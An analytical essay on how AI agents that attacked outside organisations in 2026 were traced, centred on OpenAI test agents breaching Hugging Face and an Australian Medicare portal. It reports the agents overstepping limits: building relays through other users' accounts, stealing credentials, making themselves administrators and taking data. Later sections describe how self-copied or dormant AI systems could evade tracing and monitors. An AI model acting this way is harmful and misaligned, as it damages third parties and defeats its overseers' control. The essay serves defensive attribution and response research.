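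At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. Investigators found that agents in an earlier test had stored a file with an unnamed outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there that the agents had been using for storage since 9 July. The account belonged to a user whose credentials had leaked, so this trace too led to an account holder who wasn't involved.

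The files preserved from the account included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It also said its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to the agents.

OpenAI made the link less than a day and a half after the alarm. It did not mention a subpoena or police request in its account of how this happened, although Hugging Face had reported the attack to the authorities. Each company's records were much more informative once it could compare them with the other's.

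The three matches weren't equally strong. A shared credential is good evidence only if it was secret. Two unrelated intruders could have found the same two credentials in a public leak, but coincidence is much less likely if the credentials came from inside Hugging Face's systems, because an intruder would have had to break in to get them. OpenAI doesn't say where they came from, and concludes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

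The Organization 1 account has the same weakness, since an agent had found its credentials in a public archive. The hostname is better evidence because it pointed specifically to OpenAI.

A rough calculation shows why several matches are so much better than one. Let r be how many times likelier a match is if the two incidents are the same than if they are unrelated. After k independent matches:

odds that they are the same = starting odds × r^k

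If the investigators began with a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) and r is 20 for each match, one match raises the chance to 17%, two to 80% and three to 99%. These numbers are invented, and the matches weren't fully independent. Somebody who searched public leaks could have found both the credentials and the account, in which case the second match adds less than the formula suggests.

The details of how the companies made the link come mainly from OpenAI. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Hugging Face does accept in its timeline that the agents were OpenAI's.

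### Whether Hugging Face could have known sooner

OpenAI's account doesn't establish when Hugging Face first saw the hostname or whether anyone there recognised it before 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing who was responsible.

Hugging Face may already have had the evidence, though. The disclosure mentions a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. That figure is very probably an early count of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from the sandbox's logs. If so, the company had those logs by 16 July. If they included the hostname, Hugging Face had it at least four days before the two companies compared findings.

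Hugging Face had the hostname but may not have recognised it as OpenAI's. The hostname may have contained OpenAI's name, or it may have been a string that only OpenAI's staff would know. Even if the name was obvious, Hugging Face would have been rash to accuse OpenAI on that basis alone, because a server that appears in an attacker's logs can belong to the operator or to another victim, or the attacker may have planted its name to mislead investigators. In this case, OpenAI's server was both the operator's machine and one of the agents' targets.

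When OpenAI called on 17 July, Hugging Face could have sent it a list of the hostnames and outside accounts from the attack and asked it to search its own systems for them. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any such exchange. A company has reasons not to share evidence with every customer who calls during an investigation, and OpenAI was presumably one of many. But such a list need not reveal anything about other customers, and sharing it might have identified the source of the attack three days earlier.

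An ordinary address trace might also have worked. On 12 July, the agents downloaded a 731-megabyte file of private CyberGym data to the sandbox. A few hours later, they downloaded the same file to OpenAI's test environment through OpenAI's package server. Unless the traffic passed through another relay, Hugging Face's logs should contain an address that OpenAI owned or rented. RDAP or a cloud provider's allocation records would then have led to OpenAI.

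Few people would have noticed that address by chance, because OpenAI was a customer and its addresses presumably appeared in Hugging Face's logs regularly. But an investigator who checked who else had downloaded the stolen file would have had a good chance of finding it.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, nobody was trying to trace the intrusion. Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, learned of it from OpenAI almost three months later.

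Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

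OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, through the agency's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email during a daily check of the mailbox on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of it nine days after the email.

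The unattended mailbox accounts for less than 36 hours of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

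The victim can lose evidence during such a delay. If a provider along the agent's route deleted its records after 90 days, the records from 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability.

This may not count as a hack. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agent didn't need an account or password because it went through the public reporting interface. Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government was still considering whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law.

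But according to the same email, the agent made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. That goes well beyond looking up statistics, and most people would call it hacking if a person had done it. Whether anyone intended it and how much damage it did are separate questions. The damage may have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

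Confirming the vulnerability doesn't prove that OpenAI's agent used it on 19 June. To check that, Services Australia would have to find the agent's requests in its own server logs. OpenAI offered supporting evidence, and the most useful would be the address and exact time of each request. The agency would then use an address to test what the operator had already admitted, rather than to identify the operator.

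### Whether log reviews identified the source

In the Medicare case, at least, OpenAI identified the source of the attack by reviewing its own logs, not by address tracing. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency.

This is only partly true of Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation found the credentials, but the companies made the link by comparing them with evidence Hugging Face had collected itself. Some of that evidence came from the sandbox, and an address may well have led Hugging Face there. If so, the address trace would have stopped at the tenant, as in the bakery's case, but still supplied part of the proof.

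OpenAI's logs also had to be followed up before they could be used to identify anyone. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders linked to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a server. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later.

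Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't know why AI companies weren't analysing their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since expanded the software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions, and estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, and an alert doesn't help much if the people who get it let the test continue, as happened after the alarm of 27 June.

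An advantage of log reviews is that an operator can search its agents' commands for the names of outside organisations, without needing a source port or another company's allocation records. The operator can also find attacks that the victims never noticed. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. It would be useful to know how many had already noticed something.

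OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A smaller company might not be able to afford that, or might not have kept the logs.

The victim also depends on the operator to share its findings. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records, and that OpenAI hadn't agreed by 27 July. Without those records, Hugging Face can't fully check OpenAI's account of what happened.

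Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that they happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The operator again announced the incidents itself, but a victim may still have noticed first. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it wasn't aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. This is more reassuring the more of its logs the company has searched.

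Publicly known cases probably overstate how effective log reviews are compared with address tracing. An AI company's announcement that its agents attacked somebody makes international news, but a victim who traces an address to an AI company and settles the matter by phone may never publish anything. An attack that neither side notices goes unrecorded.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
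|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 9–13 July, inside Hugging Face from 11 July | 19 June (18 June in UTC) |
| Victim aware of the intrusion | Between 11 and 13 July | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Operator aware that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim told who was responsible | 20 July | 10 September, by email |
| Time from first act to that message | 11 days | 83 days |
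| Linking evidence | Two shared credentials, an OpenAI hostname and the Organization 1 account | OpenAI's records of its own agent |

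## What this record implies for locating a dangerous AI system

Taking a command-and-control (C2) server offline cuts off the infected machines that connect to it, but blocking the address an AI agent attacks from may achieve much less. That address may belong to a sandbox where the agent runs its commands, while the model that generates them runs on another company's processors.

Attackers can also put a relay in front of a C2 server, so the difference is one of degree, but the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how large it can be. According to OpenAI, agents wrote a very long web address containing a small program and had a public screenshot service open it. The service's browser ran the program, which requested data from other systems, and the agents read the responses in the screenshot. In one case the data came from Hugging Face, whose logs would presumably have recorded a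 visit from a screenshot company.

### From the victim to the processors

An agent has at least two parts. The model reads text and writes text. The agent software, an ordinary program, sends the model its task, reads the reply and carries out any command in it, often by passing it to a sandbox. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next command. Each part can run at a different company, so a full trace has four links:

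| Link | Record that joins the two ends | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim to sandbox | Address, port and time, plus the allocation record | The victim and the sandbox's cloud provider |
| Sandbox to agent software | Log of who sent the sandbox its commands | The sandbox's tenant, or the company that runs the sandbox service |
| Agent software to model service | Log of requests to the model, with the customer account | The AI company |
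| Model service to processors | Record of which machines answered a request | The AI company or its cloud provider |

Addresses become less useful as the trace moves from one service to the next. A sandbox service may receive commands from thousands of customers through one web interface, so the access key identifies the customer better than the address does. The same is true of the model service. Flow logs may show that the agent software contacted an AI company, but thousands of other programs do that too.

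The AI company could search by time or by content. If the victim's log contains an unusual file name, the same name may appear in one of the model's replies. The company can search for that name only if it has kept the replies.

The last link matters least for stopping an agent. A large AI company runs many copies of a model and spreads requests among them, so the agent's next request may go to a different building. Whoever controls the service can stop the agent without knowing which processors it used.

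### A model served by its developer

Suppose a customer of an AI company runs agent software on a rented instance and uses a sandbox somewhere else. An address trace can reach the sandbox and, if the sandbox's tenant helps, the instance running the agent software. The trace ends there because the next address belongs to the AI company and doesn't distinguish one customer from another.

Stopping the sandbox removes one tool, which the agent may be able to replace quickly. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents set up a relay on Hugging Face at 20:49 UTC and were using it five minutes later. At 21:08 they built another relay through the first, using a different user's account.

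Stopping the agent software works until the operator starts it elsewhere. Closing the customer's account at the AI company stops every agent that depends on that account, and the company can also withdraw the model from everyone.

In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator and had full access to its own machines, which should have made locating the system as easy as possible. Its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July. But the main model behind the intrusion belonged to a family that was also running elsewhere in the company. By 23 July, teams had reported that all work involving that family was shut down. They then found another saved version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm.

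Other agents can also use what a stopped agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found an encrypted signing key, the material to decrypt it and some code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server. They used these to make themselves administrators.

### An open-weight model on rented processors

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without its developer's help. An operator can put the model, the agent software and the sandbox on one rented machine. This setup is the one most like a C2 server, because an address trace ends at the customer renting the machine, and stopping the machine stops that copy of the model.

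If a provider closes the account, the operator can download the weights again and rent from another company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, rates cutting off an account as highly feasible, but says a provider can't currently act against a particular model without looking at its customers' code or data. So a provider that has closed one account can't easily check whether other accounts are running the same model.

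*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its weights, as only a partial identifier, since all agents that run the same release share it. A search for the hash could return thousands of innocent customers. It would also miss an operator who had altered the weights even slightly, because any change produces a different hash.

If the operator owns the processors, there may be no cloud provider to ask. The trace then ends at an internet connection. The internet provider can cut off the connection but can't switch off the machine.

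### A copied model on hijacked accounts

More speculatively, somebody could steal a model's weights, or the model could copy them itself, and the copies could run in the accounts of tenants who know nothing about it. An address trace would then end at a business like the bakery. Shutting down that business's instance would stop one copy and might alert the others.

Investigators would need to find something the copies had in common, such as the IP address used to log in to each account. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so transferring them should stand out in the flow logs of an account that normally runs a web shop.

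Finding most of the copies may not be enough. If investigators have a chance q of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all n copies is:

q^n

If investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each copy of the system, they would find all 20 of 20 copies 36% of the time, and all 50 of 50 copies 8% of the time. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once people relax their emergency measures. A dormant copy sends no traffic, so investigators would have no address to report.

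### How long a full trace would take

Nobody seems to have timed a complete trace from a victim to a model, but the times for separate stages allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that two providers stand between the victim and the AI company, that each stage starts when the previous one ends, and that all the necessary records exist.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim notices the attack | At once | 2 days | Assumption; the slow figure is one reading of Hugging Face's case |
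| Victim reports it to the right provider | 1 hour | 1 day | Assumption |
| Sandbox's provider hands over records | 8 hours | 10 days | EU limits for emergency and ordinary orders |
| Agent software's provider hands over records | 8 hours | 10 days | The same limits |
| AI company stops the model | 5.6 hours | 10 days | OpenAI, from the alarm to the first stopped tests and to the last shutdown |
| Total | About 23 hours | 33 days | |

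The EU figures are legal deadlines, not measured response times. The times in the fast column also apply only if an authority issues each order immediately and the attack endangers lives or critical infrastructure. The worst case is much longer than the slow column shows, since two mutual legal assistance requests would take 20 months at the average speed.

Stopping only the sandbox would be quicker. If its provider acted as fast as registrars did on reported phishing domains (70 minutes on average), the sandbox would be offline about two hours after the victim noticed the attack. If the first two stages took as long as in the slow column and the provider then took 4.3 days, the average for reported exploit servers, it would take just over a week.

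OpenAI dates the agents' first command on one of Hugging Face's machines to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. If both estimates start then, they compare with the real intrusion as follows:

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What the trace would have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command | Fast: Hugging Face notices |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Collected cloud credentials from several machines | |
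| 11 July, 18:17 | | Fast: sandbox stopped |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Took the key to Hugging Face's private network | |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Had administrator-level access in several clusters | |
| 12 July, 14:43 | | Fast: model stopped |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Connected the sandbox to the private network | |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded source code | |
| 18 July | | Slow: sandbox stopped |
| 13 August | | Slow: model stopped |

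The fast trace would have come too late to prevent the administrator access, but early enough to protect the source code. The slow trace would have come too late to protect anything. Stopping the sandbox at 18:17 might have delayed the agents only briefly, because they had other relays.

Adding relays also favours the attacker. Each additional relay at another provider would add eight hours to the fast trace or ten days to the slow one, whereas the agents set up two relays in 19 minutes in May.

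### Identity checks for large customers

Several proposals could shorten the trace or make it unnecessary, but they don't help equally in the three situations:

| Proposal | Model served by its developer | Open-weight model on rented processors | Copies on hijacked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks above a compute threshold | Names a developer who is usually known already | Misses most operators, who use too little | Verifies the wrong person |
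| Agent identifiers | Could lead to the responsible account | The operator can leave them out | The copies can leave them out |
| Signed traffic | Could show whose agent sent a request | The operator doesn't have to sign | An unsigned request reveals nothing |
| Emergency contacts | Could remove most of the waiting | Reach the provider, but nobody can recall the model | Help providers look for other copies |

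*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify customers who use enough computing power to train a leading AI model. Providers already bill by the hour for each processor, so they can calculate how much computing power a customer uses without looking at its data. Providers would check the company's registration, managers and beneficial owners, and watch for use that didn't match the customer's stated purpose.

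The threshold would exempt nearly everyone who only runs a model. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the level of GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Someone who rents eight AI processors at, say, $3 an hour each spends $24 an hour and would need almost 240 years to spend that much. Newer processors do more calculations per dollar, but the renter would still be far below the threshold. Egan and Heim's paper does not cover the computing power used to run models.

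They do mention an AI model that seeks more computing power the way a computer worm does, and say that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This might stop a model that opened an account under an invented name, but not one using the bakery's account, because the bakery is a legitimate entity. A bakery that suddenly rents AI processors should look odd to its provider, but it would be so far below the threshold that the scheme wouldn't require anyone to check.

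Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records that help investigators after an incident. They think providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model. They give disabling a worm-like AI system as an example of enforcement, but they also think a provider can't identify such a system without seeing inside customers' accounts. An abuse report could partly solve this problem, because the provider can close an account once somebody has traced the attack to it.

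In the paper, companies that offer ready-made models over the internet don't count as compute providers, so separate rules would have to cover the customer accounts that matter when a developer serves its own model.

### Identifiers and signatures for agents

An agent identifier is a label an agent presents when it deals with others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that IP addresses may not reliably identify a particular running agent. It compares agent identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let an administrator restrict one program without shutting down the whole computer.

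*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) likewise proposes identifiers for individual running copies. It suggests that naming the user may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure. A small shop that received an agent's login attempts might then get an identifier without the user's name.

Someone still has to connect the identifier to an account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within one provider's systems, and recommends being able to map between them. A victim could report the global identifier and the provider could look up the local one, much as it now looks up the instance behind a public IP address.

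*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an identifier that the deployer, the company or person who puts the agent to work, attaches to what the agent sends out. An honest AI company would attach it, but a criminal using an open-weight model would not, and neither would a model that had copied itself.

Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but they would first have to recognise which visitors are agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is easier for a service that deals only with agents than for one that other software also uses, and that requiring identifiers from all software may not be feasible. It also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

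Identifiers could be more useful inside an AI company, because the company can enforce them. OpenAI had given many of its test environments the same login for the package server, so the login alone couldn't show which agent had done what. Separate logins would have made it easier to tell the agents apart, at least until the agents stole an administrator's access.

Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the IETF, has an agent's operator sign each web request with a private key. The website checks the signature with the matching public key, which it gets from a directory the operator publishes. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key sent the request, even if it came from an address that many senders share.

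Signed requests could have helped in the Medicare case. If the agent had signed its requests, Services Australia would have had OpenAI's name in its logs, though someone would still have had to check them. Signing would have done little for Hugging Face, because the agents there worked through other people's services and had no reason to sign anything on OpenAI's behalf.

### Emergency contacts

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public mailbox, and its first call to Hugging Face in July was an ordinary customer inquiry. A list of people at AI companies and cloud providers who could answer at any hour would be an easy improvement. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend better coordination across industries and countries, and regular exercises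 to test how AI companies escalate an alarm.

If the two providers in the fast estimate each answered within one hour instead of eight, the total would fall from about 23 hours to under nine. The AI company could also act faster. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a worrying signal from its monitoring software, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If it treated a call from a cloud provider the same way, the whole trace would take about four hours.

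Sharing the evidence with the model's developer would help most when the developer serves the model itself. With an open-weight model, the developer may recognise its own product in the evidence but can't switch it off. If copies are running on hijacked accounts, one cloud provider could send other providers the login addresses and file names it found, so they could search their own networks.

A contact list would also attract people who wanted to shut down a competitor, so each company would need a way to check who was calling. Egan and Heim point out that American antitrust law may also limit what competing cloud companies can tell each other, and they ask the government for guidance.

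### What a location is worth in an emergency

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. It examines destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power. It concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable.

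One strong electromagnetic pulse would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult because it has many redundant connections, and a capable AI might find its own routes. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it.

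Vermeer thinks that if responders can identify specific targets, narrower measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better. This is a strong argument for being able to trace an AI system, but the trace has to identify the data centre where the model is running. If the sandbox is in a different data centre, cutting power there would leave the model running.

Responders also need to know who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and stressed the need to attribute the attack quickly. A trace that stopped at a hijacked account in a Chinese data centre could make things worse if responders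 mistook the account's owner for the attacker.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, addressed the same problem in 2026. He proposed escalating measures against a hostile system, from isolating particular targets to denying it computing power and, in the worst case, shutting down power grids. Responders would then have to remove the system before lifting the restrictions.

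He leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should work even when both work badly. That is sensible planning, but responders who don't know where a system is running would have to shut down much more.

### A system that nobody reports

An address trace starts with a complaint, so it can't find a system that nobody has reason to complain about. A model could copy itself, gather money and computing power, and avoid attacking anyone until it was ready. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger. They add that detection now relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, and that a model may behave differently during tests.

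The objection holds for that quiet period, and the Medicare case shows that even a real intrusion can go unreported for months. But a quiet system still has to run on hardware that somebody pays for. If it uses a hijacked account, the first complaint may come from a tenant with an unexpectedly large bill. That complaint would lead to the processors more directly than a victim's log would, because the provider already knows which instances it is charging for.

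If the system pays its own bills, the provider would have to find it among ordinary customers. Suppose 10,000 tenants are each running a large model and one of those models is dangerous. A test that caught 99% of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones would flag about 100 innocent tenants, so each flagged tenant would have only about a 1% chance of running the dangerous model. The methods that Heim and colleagues consider feasible couldn't narrow the search even that far, because they can detect that a tenant is running a large model but not what the model is doing.

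A developer that serves its own model can search the model's replies and commands, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare intrusion. When a copy runs on somebody else's processors, nobody has that record, except perhaps the copy itself.
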